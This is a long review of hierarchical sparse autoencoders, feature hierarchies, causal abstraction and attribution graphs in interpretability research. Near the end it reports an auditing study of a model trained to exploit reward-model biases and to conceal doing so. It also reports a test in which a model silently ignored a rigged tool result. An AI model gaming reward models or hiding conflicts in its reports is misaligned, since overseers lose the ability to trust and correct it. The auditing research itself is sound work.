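Cao and colleagues therefore move idle children to parents that could use them. For each parent, they add up the training loss on the inputs where it fires, so parents that fire often or leave large errors get high totals. They then assign child slots one at a time, each to the parent with the highest total loss per child, counting the new child.

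Suppose three parents have totals of 12, 7 and 2, and there are five places to fill. The five largest ratios, in order, are 12, 7, 12/2 = 6, 12/3 = 4 and 7/2 = 3.5, so the first parent gets three children, the second gets two and the third gets none. Several countries use this procedure, called the D'Hondt method, to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

The procedure moves only latents that have not fired for more than 10 million tokens. It first runs after 3,000 training steps and then at longer intervals. Halfway through training, latents that are still inactive are detached from their parents so they can fire freely.

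The links therefore reflect where the dictionary needs more capacity rather than which concepts are related. A child acquires a suitable meaning only after it is linked to its new parent, as it learns to reduce that parent's errors. If a child fires regularly under an unsuitable parent, the algorithm doesn't move it.

In one test with four levels, 8% of the latents at one level were idle at the end of training when the tree was fixed. With reallocation, almost none were idle at any level after 40,000 steps. Yet Cao and colleagues list a high number of idle latents as a limitation of their main models. The difference is probably because both test runs used the extra term for reviving latents at every level. The main models used it only at the top, which improved reconstruction but left more latents idle. Cao's team doubt that better reallocation can solve the problem, and suggest a softer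 rule that would let a child fire weakly without its parent.

### Results on GPT-2 Small

In Cao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE had less absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE, and about as little as a Matryoshka SAE. It rebuilt the vectors better than both. With a quarter as many latents, it had less absorption and splitting than the Matryoshka SAE, but with twice as many, the two were about equal.

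The main test measured the share of parent-child pairs that met both activation coverage and the reconstruction condition. Tree SAEs had far more such pairs than the other designs. The links stored in the tree also did slightly better than links found in the same SAE with masked cosine similarity. But the design guarantees activation coverage and trains for the reconstruction condition, so the test partly measures whether training met its objective. Some stored pairs still failed the reconstruction condition.

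Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, which suggests they represent different cases of their parent rather than duplicate each other. In one tree, a latent for company names split off from a more general latent and then divided further.

Few of the active latents are in the lower levels. At an L0 of 32, the deepest of four levels has only about two. Cao's team set the number at each level to match the Matryoshka SAE, so these numbers don't show how much of GPT-2's representation is hierarchical.

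### Latents with several parents, or none

In all these designs, a child has at most one parent. An H-SAE has to learn "Chicago" twice to place it under both "cities" and "the Midwest".

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with the Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE), whose links form a directed acyclic graph. The method compares whole sets of parents, including the empty set, instead of judging one link at a time. It accepts a set only if all the parents usually fire when the child does, the parents together reproduce much of the child's contribution, and adding the child still improves the reconstruction. The set must also reproduce the child's contribution better than any smaller subset and any other candidate set of the same size. The graph then guides further training, after which the method rebuilds it from scratch and repeats the cycle.

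The second requirement uses the score

support = 1 − ‖f_child − Σ f_parent‖² / ‖f_child‖²

with both squared lengths averaged over the child's activations. If a corgi latent contributes p + c and a dog latent contributes p, the support is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the corgi latent contributes only c, the support is 1 − 2 = −1, and the method rejects the link. The score suits dictionaries like the HSAE's, where children carry their parents' directions, but it would reject the kind of link that an H-SAE stores.

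Shen and colleagues tested several designs on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The AG-SAE identified every feature's parents correctly. The HSAE recovered 23 features and the Tree SAE recovered ten, but each found the right parent for only two of the eight features with a single parent. This failure is more serious than their failure on the features with two parents, where neither could have succeeded.

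On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, about 65% of the AG-SAE's 30,720 latents had neither a parent nor a child. Among those with parents, 24% had more than one. The method didn't set the depth in advance, and the longest path had nine levels.

One latent for appellants in court cases had three parents: one for the language of appeals, one for words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and one for parties to a lawsuit. All three parents fired together on 91% of the tokens where the child fired. The child fired on 99% of the tokens where all three parents fired, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent fired. A tree allows each latent only one parent, so it would have lost the combination that identifies the child.

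The table compares the designs, with Hill and colleagues' version of the H-SAE listed separately.

| Design | Depth | How it sets links | Parents per child | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | Two levels | Each parent has its own small SAE from the start | One | Gemma 2-2B | Children often contribute almost nothing |
| Hill and colleagues' version | Two levels below labelled concepts | As in the H-SAE | One | Image classifiers | Correcting a discovered concept can reduce accuracy |
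| HSAE | Four levels | Most similar encoder row, updated every 5,000 steps | None or one | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B | Parents are often silent when their children fire |
| Tree SAE | Two or four levels | Idle children go to parents with the most remaining error | None or one | GPT-2 Small | Many latents never fire |
| AG-SAE | Not fixed; up to nine levels found | Compares complete sets of parents | None, one or several | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3.5-2B | Leaves most latents outside the hierarchy |

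## How good are the hierarchies found so far?

Most researchers have judged their hierarchies by their own measures, so we can't compare the published results directly. Grandien and colleagues proposed seven requirements for a hierarchy of general and specific concepts and used them to score six kinds of SAE. They found that latents often form sensible groups, but most of the graphs have only about two levels, and the strengths of parents and children are often inconsistent. All their tests used images. For text, the evidence comes mainly from selected examples, artificial data and tests on narrower questions.

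### Seven requirements

Grandien's team accept any child that is a more specific property within its parent's scope. In their example, a latent for tennis has children for "tennis racket" and "tennis serve", even though a racket isn't a kind of tennis.

| Requirement | In the tennis example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Readable concepts | People can recognise what each latent stands for | Similarity of the images on which a latent fires |
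| Children more specific than parents | "Tennis racket" is narrower than "tennis" | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Similar siblings | Rackets and serves both concern tennis | Average cosine between the siblings' typical images |
| Child implies parent | "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does | P(parent fires, given that the child fires) |
| Parent at least as strong | Evidence for a serve is also evidence for tennis | P(parent's strength ≥ child's, given that both fire) |
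| Frequent refinement | "Tennis" usually fires with at least one child | P(some child fires, given that the parent fires) |
| Correlated strengths | Clearer rackets go with a stronger "tennis" | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The first score, called monosemanticity, is

s = Σ aᵢaⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

where aᵢ is the latent's strength on image i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and eᵢ is the image model's vector for that image. Both sums run over pairs of images. If a latent fires equally on three images whose pairwise cosines are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, it scores 0.6. Photographs of rackets should resemble one another more than photographs of tennis in general, so a child should score higher than its parent.

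Grandien's team checked this on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found 94% of the links in the expected order. But the ImageNet labels are accurate, whereas a latent can fire on unrelated images. Such a latent also gets a low monosemanticity score, so a low score could mean either that a child is too broad or that it is noisy.

A made-up example with one parent and one child shows how the last four scores differ.

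| Image | Strength of "tennis" | Strength of "tennis racket" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |

The tennis latent fires on all four images that activate the racket latent, so the implication score is 1. It is at least as strong as the racket latent on three of those four, which gives a score of 0.75. The racket latent fires on four of the five tennis images, so the refinement score is 0.8. But the correlation is −1, the worst possible, because the tennis latent weakens as the racket latent gets stronger.

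These rules need not hold for every image. A model may identify a racket with high confidence but its type, tennis or squash, with low confidence. Grandien's team therefore expect parents to be at least as strong as their children only on average.

### Six designs compared

The vectors came from three models. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images. Gemma received images with no text prompt. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents, of which 64 could be active at once.

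The H-SAE stores its own links. For the other designs, Grandien's team linked latents that fired together, with a threshold of 0.9. This threshold largely fixes the implication score in advance, so the other scores are more informative. These are the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

| Design | Latents in the graph | Deepest level | Latents at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
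| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2 | 0 |

The plain TopK SAE has no mechanism for learning a hierarchy, but its graph scored well on specificity and sibling similarity. However, parent latents seldom fired together with any of their children, and the firing strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent. The EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of latents, did no better.

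In the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, most latents in the graph were broad, and children were not clearly more specific than their parents. In the one with nested sparsity, specific latents fired more often and more consistently with their parents. This need not conflict with the earlier calculation in which nesting by sparsity favoured absorption, because that calculation allowed only one active latent at the sparsest level. This SAE allowed 64, which leaves room for both a parent and its child.

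Some of the extra depth in the nested-sparsity graph may come from separating near-copies of a concept rather than narrower kinds of it. About 1,700 latents, roughly half of the graph, fired together with a sibling on more than half of the images that activated either. Most of these possible duplicates were below the first level. The gap in specificity was also clear only between the first two levels.

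Masked cosine similarity did produce a graph for matching pursuit. When both latents fired, the parent was at least as strong as the child 94% of the time. But parents fired on only 12% of their children's activations, and only 3% of children were more specific than their parents, so the 94% score alone doesn't make this a good hierarchy.

The H-SAE's latents fired consistently by design, since a child can't fire without its parent. But the images that activated a given latent were hardly more alike than random ones, and almost no child was more specific than its parent. One parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms, but their children had no clear connection to either theme. Grandien's team attribute the problem mainly to incoherent children rather than to parents and children being in reverse order.

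The designs ranked similarly on all three image models. The sizes of the graphs also changed little between training runs, but the links may have differed.

### Soft absorption

In ordinary (hard) absorption, a narrow child latent stops its parent from firing. Grandien's team also found a soft form, in which the parent still fires, but more weakly as the child fires more strongly, as in the tennis table.

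The earlier dog and corgi example shows how one can turn into the other. Suppose the dog latent's encoder row is p − δc, where δ measures how far absorption has gone. On a text with the vector p + sc, in which "corgi" has strength s, the dog latent's strength is

(p − δc) · (p + sc) = 1 − δs

With δ = 0.3, this is 0.7 for s = 1, 0.4 for s = 2 and 0.1 for s = 3. For s = 4 it is negative, so the latent does not fire. A test that checks only whether the parent fires would detect no problem until s = 4.

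Every design that produced a graph had an average correlation above zero, but each had many parents with negative correlations. Soft absorption would also affect labels, because researchers usually name a latent from its strongest examples, and these would tend to leave out the clearest cases of its children.

Low scores for strength don't always mean absorption. Peng and colleagues describe features in which the child is naturally stronger than the parent, such as p + 2c. A faithful dictionary would give "dog" a strength of 1 and "corgi" a strength of 2, so it would fail the requirement that the parent be at least as strong as the child. A faithful dictionary would also show no correlation between the two strengths if the model sets them independently. A negative correlation is better evidence of soft absorption than a weaker parent or a lack of correlation.

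*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also questions the usual description of hard absorption. It examines 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and finds that none lies inside its supposed parent, though the two concepts overlap. In one SAE, a latent for "st" fires in place of the latent for "s" on some of the words they share. If "inside" means firing only where the parent fires, this result is almost true by definition, because an absorbing latent fires where its parent does not. But it confirms that a graph based on firing will miss these links.

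### Why did the H-SAE look better on text?

Muchane and colleagues concluded that their H-SAE had learned a meaningful hierarchy from Gemma 2-2B. Besides the marriage and airport examples, they report a parent feature for the San Francisco Bay Area with a child for Stanford, and a parent for question words with children for "what", "where" and "who". But they don't report how often children are more specific than their parents across the whole dictionary, so their examples could be unusually good.

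The two H-SAEs also differed greatly in size. Grandien's team used 361 parents with 16 children each, to keep the number of latents about the same across designs. Muchane's team used up to about 16,000 parents. Both allowed 32 parents to fire at once, so the average parent fired on about 9% of the images in Grandien's H-SAE but only 0.2% of the text tokens in Muchane's largest. A parent that fires on 9% of images may mix many subjects, and 16 children may be too few to separate them.

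The amount of training data differed too. The text H-SAE learned from a billion vectors. CC3M, the image collection, has about three million images, and Grandien's team set aside a million of them for building and testing the graphs. For Gemma-4, they trained on 14 million vectors (280 patches from each of 50,000 images) and saw a similar pattern, so using one vector per image doesn't fully explain the poor result.

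Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One is to train an image H-SAE with thousands of parents and check whether its children become coherent. The other is to apply the seven scores to the text H-SAE, using similarity between passages instead of images. Until these are done, the image results are a reason to distrust selected examples, but they don't show that the H-SAE fails on text.

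### Tests with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so some researchers test SAEs on artificial vectors with features they chose themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The test arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each parent has four children, at most one of which can be active at a time, and a child's strength rises with its parent's.

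The test compared five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes did best. Its latents detected their matching features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct answers. It was still the best when the trees had six levels below the top instead of three. The design of the test may have helped it, because its smallest nested dictionary had 128 latents, one for each tree.

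A graph could miss many true links even when its features have an F1 score of 0.88. Suppose a parent latent fires on 88% of the cases it should, 88% of its child's activations are correct, and the errors are independent. The parent would then fire on between 77% and 89% of the child's activations, so a graph with a threshold of 0.9 would omit this true link. The benchmark scores the features, not the links between them.

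Matching pursuit rebuilt the vectors best but was poor at recovering the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its latents became less accurate. The method seems to have used accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the vectors. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, the same design had recovered small artificial trees better than any other, so results on small trees may not hold for large ones.

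*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a harsher test, which placed 3,200 independent features in only 100 dimensions. Every SAE had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered 7% to 9%.

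Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the typical largest overlap between N features in D dimensions as √(ln N / D). By this formula, features overlap about two and a half times as much in the harsher test as in SynthSAEBench. They consider the overlap in SynthSAEBench comparable to that of a billion features in Gemma-2-2B, so the harsher test may understate how well SAEs work on real models. But the SAEs in that test found mostly the most common features. Since a child feature is never more common than its parent, the lowest levels of a hierarchy would be the first to go missing.

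Researchers can also supply a known answer during training. *TaxoSAE* (2026) adds a loss that aligns the latents of stacked SAEs with a given taxonomy. On two sets of factual questions, this made it easier to read concepts from the model and to control its answers. Concepts that the researchers had not linked to any latent still activated the right broader category, so the alignment wasn't just memorised. However, the method needs an existing taxonomy, and the ones tested had three levels and at most 18 entries at the bottom.

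### Would random features look as good?

A readable hierarchy is weak evidence about a model if random features would produce one too. Korznikov and colleagues tested this for individual latents by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at or near random values. The version that most closely matched a normal SAE had to keep each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

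| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels in predicting when latents fire | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Training can make these directions less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn until it has a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. The latent can then capture much of the feature, especially since the encoder is also free to learn. A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions and trained only the decoder and each latent's firing threshold. About 30% of its latents still had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, although it explained only 60% of the variance.

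In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead. In many settings, SAEs trained on these untrained models got readability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. One likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each word its own vector. A latent that fires on "corgi" is easy to label, but the label describes the text, not anything the model has learned.

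Broad latents, such as one that fires on all dog breeds, might be better evidence of learning than narrow ones, because an untrained network has no obvious reason to give "corgi" and "dachshund" a shared direction. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines and measures of how abstract latents are. A direct control for a hierarchy would be to build a second graph from an untrained copy of the model and compare the two. The baselines in Grandien's study are mostly simpler reference values, such as 0.5 for the chance that a child is more specific than its parent.

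A good control removes the meaning of a hierarchy but keeps everything else, as the shuffled word vectors did in the debate about the geometry of concepts. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* gives an example of a meaningless hierarchy, in which the child category {dog, sandwich, running} lies inside a parent category that also contains France, scientist and diamond.

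Zhang and colleagues used a similar control on SAEs for Pythia-160m. They replaced the children in WordNet families with children from other families and repeated their analysis 500 times. None of the shuffled versions matched the correlations for real families in two layers (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 repetitions). An alternative measure in one of the layers was not significant (p = 0.108). The control kept family sizes the same but didn't fully match other properties, such as how common the words were, so these could still explain part of the result.

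The benchmarks also need controls. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests them on data from SynthSAEBench, using SAEs with random weights, an SAE with shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect SAE that is given the true features. A useful benchmark should score the perfect SAE far above the others. Researchers could check hierarchy scores the same way, by comparing the true tree with a copy whose links are shuffled.

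### Angels, swimming pools and billiards

One of the CLIP graphs places angels, along with various kinds of bird, under a latent for birds. Grandien's team suggest that the model groups birds and angels because both have wings and feathers. If so, the link may be correct and the parent's label wrong, since "winged figures" would fit every child. A researcher could check whether the parent also fires on other winged things, such as fairies and butterflies.

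The graph that puts swimming pools and billiards under "pool" probably links them because CLIP's captions use that word for both. If so, the link should be absent from DINOv2, which was trained without captions. A classifier trained on CLIP's vectors could also test whether the two kinds of image share a direction that other images lack. If they do, the grouping describes CLIP correctly.

Other groupings are probably errors. An automatic method gave the label "asheville" to a latent that mainly fires on birds in flight against an open sky, and some of its children fire on images of the moon or plants. These concepts have little in common and may just often occur together in the images. Under a parent labelled "moroccan", several children fire on placeholder graphics and other noise. The political words that Cao and colleagues found under "time" are a similar error in text.

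Whether an odd link is useful also depends on what the reader wants to know. The link between billiards and swimming pools doesn't help someone looking for a taxonomy of sports, but anyone who plans to suppress CLIP's "pool" latent to hide swimming pools needs to know about it, because the change might also affect pictures of billiard tables.

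## Does a hierarchy of concepts explain what the model does?

A tree of concepts can be accurate and still not explain how the model gets from its input to its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Features for both "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" were active. A hierarchy could list both under "number endings", but it wouldn't show why the model answered 491 rather than 492. To explain that, researchers need to know how features affect each other and the output. They also need to know whether a broad summary of the features predicts the same effects as the individual features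 do.

### When is a coarse description valid?

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a simple description matches a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a foundation for interpretability. Let L be the network and H a simpler description of it. A function τ translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω translates changes to L into changes to H. The description is valid if

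τ(result of L after change i) = result of H after change ω(i)

for every change i that ω covers. In other words, changing the network and then summarising the result must give the same answer as changing the summary directly.

The usual change is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy some internal values from the source run into the base run. They make the corresponding swap in the simple description and compare its output with the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

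A small network from the same paper shows how a description can pass or fail. The network takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and calculates three intermediate values:

- y₁ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
- y₂ = x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative
- y₃ = x₁ + x₂

Its output is half the sum of the three intermediate values, which is always the larger of the two numbers. For 5 and 3, these values are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

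Two simple descriptions of this network both give the right answer for every pair of inputs. In the "gap" description, the network finds the gap between the numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the result. In the "comparison" description, it finds which number is larger and outputs that number. The table shows what happens when y₁ and y₂ come from a different source input while the base input stays at 5 and 3.

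| Source input | Network's output | "Gap" predicts | "Comparison" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 and 1 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

The gap description passes the test on all three swaps, while the comparison description passes on one. Geiger and colleagues present the comparison description as a valid abstraction of this network, but it fails their own test because the network uses the size of the gap between the two numbers as well as which one is larger.

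### Applying the test to a parent and its children

Suppose a model has one latent for corgis and one for dachshunds, each with a strength of 0 or 1, and a hierarchy summarises both as "dog". The next layer gives the word "leash" a score of 3 × (corgi + dachshund) and the word "Queen" a score of 2 × corgi. If a researcher copies the strengths of both latents from a run on a text about dachshunds into a run on a text about corgis, the summary predicts no change, because both texts are about dogs. The score for "leash" stays at 3, but the score for "Queen" falls from 2 to 0.

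So the label "dog" is true of both latents but is a valid summary for predicting only one of the two words. A parent's name and activation coverage would not show this. The earlier experiment that moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco came closer to a causal test because it changed one level and checked the others, but the agreement was only partial.

Researchers also have to decide which parts of the network correspond to each part of the description. *Constructive* abstraction requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without such an assignment, two models can agree under every intervention while the location of each concept in the network remains unknown.

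In trained networks, the groups of neurons that carry out different steps often overlap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that looks at two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not match these steps to separate groups of neurons, but they found the steps after rotating the axes of the activation space. Rotating the axes applies the same idea as looking for features along directions instead of in single neurons, but it makes the result depend on which transformations researchers allow.

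### The objection that the test is too easy

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any reversible transformation, every algorithm for a task is a valid abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
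- Every output is reachable from every layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.

When every input produces a different activation vector, a flexible enough transformation can identify the input from its vector, compute the algorithm's next step, and substitute a vector that makes the network output the result. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the transformation performed.

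The experiments show that training can find such transformations. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm checked the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, it matched untrained Pythia language models of every size, with random weights, with 100% accuracy. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, though less closely.

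One of the transformations had low accuracy on names that it had not seen in training. Linear transformations also followed the model's own progress more closely, and came near a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this favours linear transformations, but can't justify it formally. They advise using linear transformations where there is reason to think that the model stores the concept linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

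One reply to the theorem draws on Geiger, Harding and Icard, who define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed transformations. They argue that the choice of class should depend on the explanation's purpose, especially whether it helps predict behaviour in new cases. On this view, the theorem shows that one very permissive class is useless. The failure on new names supports this reply, because an explanation that works only for familiar names predicts little. But usefulness for prediction doesn't narrow the choice to one class, so someone still has to choose.

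### Parasite features

Researchers can still be misled when they use only linear transformations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear transformation can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes inputs and another that changes the output, into what looks like a single feature that does both.

Their thought experiment uses a model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The model also has a direction for the subject's gender, which does not affect its choice of verb. We can add numbers to see how the illusion arises. Let g, for gender, be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and let n, for grammatical number, be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model writes "are" whenever n is above zero.

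| | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | is |
| Base after swapping g alone | 3 | −1 | is |
| Base after swapping the diagonal direction | 0 | 2 | are |

The diagonal direction lies at 45 degrees to both g and n. Copying the source's position along it moves the base by 3 in both g and n, so n rises from −1 to 2 and the verb changes. The reverse swap, from "man" to "woman", produces "is". A researcher who scored only swaps between the two sentences would conclude that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural. In this example, the researcher could find the mistake by running the unedited model on ordinary text, because it writes "is" for women too.

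Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real language models on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear transformations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

In a hierarchy, too, a direction labelled "dog" might combine one part that detects dogs with another that makes dog words more likely, even if the model never uses the first to control the second. Swapping the two parts separately would help to reveal this, as swapping g alone does here.

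### Attribution graphs

Instead of starting from a proposed algorithm, researchers can trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing*. They build a graph as follows:

1. They replace the model's MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents people can label. They add an error term wherever its output differs from that of the real MLPs.
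2. They hold the attention pattern fixed, so that each latent's direct effect on a later one is its strength times a constant.
3. They draw an edge for each of these effects and remove the parts of the graph that contribute little to the answer.
4. They group latents that seem to play the same role into "supernodes", by hand.

In the simplified graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". Researchers can suppress the "Texas" supernode and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

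The error terms show how much of the calculation the graph leaves unexplained. If "say Austin" receives 3 units of input from "Texas", 2 from "capital" and 1 from error terms, the labelled features account for five sixths of its input. The graph also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it does not explain why the model looked back at a particular word.

An attribution graph also helped to explain the answer of 491. It indicated that Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that it attended more to this earlier answer than to the tool's result when writing its reply. This explanation depends on the links between features and the relative strengths of those links, which a tree of concepts doesn't record.

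Supernodes resemble the parents in a hierarchy, since both let a reader treat many latents as one. But a supernode groups latents with the same role in one prompt, whereas a parent groups latents with related meanings across all texts. Corgi and dachshund latents might belong to the same supernode in a prompt about leashes and to different ones in a prompt about the royal family. A learned hierarchy could suggest groups automatically, but researchers would still need to check that the members of each group have similar effects in the prompt being studied.

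### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and transcoders describe what a model represents, but not which parts of the network carry out its computations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the obvious parts of a network's architecture don't divide it naturally. Like neurons, the attention heads that make up an attention sublayer can each respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may span several layers.

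Parameter decomposition, which Sharkey helped to develop in 2025, instead divides the weights. It looks for components that add up to the original weights and are simple, with only a few needed for any given input. A two-by-two weight matrix illustrates the idea:

| | Matrix | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | [1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5] | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
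| Component B | [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5] | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Sum | [2, 1; 1, 2] | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |

Both calculations use every entry of the original matrix, so reading the entries one by one would not separate the two calculations. After the matrix is split into components, each input needs only one of them. In the 2025 work, researchers demonstrated the approach on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

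The lowest level of a hierarchy would then consist of pieces of computation, and a broad entry would have to summarise what several pieces do together. This hierarchy would be closer to an explanation of the model's behaviour than a tree of topics is, but the pieces might not match concepts that people recognise.

### Borrowing coarse-graining from physics

Renormalisation is a well-developed theory in physics of how to discard detail safely. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose adapting it to neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. Each step of renormalisation starts with coarse-graining, which removes the finest details by averaging over them. Rescaling then adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements.

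A standard example is a row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to line up with a strength K. Averaging over every second magnet leaves a row with half as many, which behaves exactly like an ordinary row with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

If K is 1, the strength falls to 0.66 after one step and to 0.35 after two. The shorter row gives exactly the same probabilities for the remaining magnets as the full row. Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks this way as they zoom out, and relevant if it grows. A sufficiently coarse description can leave out irrelevant quantities with little error.

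This would provide a limit on how much the omitted details can matter, which feature hierarchies lack. An auditor could then stop at a broad entry knowing that nothing beneath it could change the model's behaviour by more than a stated amount. Greenspan and colleagues call the underlying condition separation of scales.

Greenspan and colleagues compare renormalisation to feature splitting, in which a "scientist" feature divides into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. But each step of renormalisation has to preserve the large-scale behaviour, and an absorbed "scientist" latent that no longer fires on Einstein is a poor summary of the latents that replaced it. The researchers also say that dictionary size is not the kind of scale they have in mind.

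The right scale for a language model is an open question. In physics, the scale is usually distance or energy, and most particles interact mainly with their neighbours. In a language model, "near" could refer to the position of words in a text, the similarity of their meanings or the distance between activation vectors. If researchers choose a scale that doesn't match how the model's parts interact, the coarse description could be full of long-range connections and harder to read than the original. The need for mostly local interactions is Simon's condition of near-decomposability in another form. The proposal is a research programme and doesn't include the claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics.

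### Do feature dictionaries help in practice?

A description can also be judged by whether it helps people do something. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts. Linear probes worked better, as they did in the first-letter experiment.

A probe needs labelled examples of its target, so SAEs might be more useful when the problem is unknown. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

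An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models. Access to an SAE did not reliably raise the agent's success rate in any setting. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents.

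The SAE contained latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no latent for the idea that connected them. That idea is a broad concept covering many narrow ones, so a hierarchy might supply it, but only if the tree or graph had a branch for "things reward models like". A tree built from meanings would probably separate the habits, putting chocolate under food and visits to the doctor under health.

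Neither DeepMind's tests nor this audit arranged the latents in a hierarchy, so the results don't show whether one would help. They do weaken the assumption that a better-organised dictionary would be useful, because the dictionary may lack the concept that matters. But Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when it reported preliminary work on a "turn-averaged" version.

### Describing an activation in words

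In the same audit, the researchers gave some agents a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation vector in ordinary text and needs no dictionary. It consists of two language models, both based on the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average error

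‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The text therefore plays the part that the latents' strengths play in an SAE.

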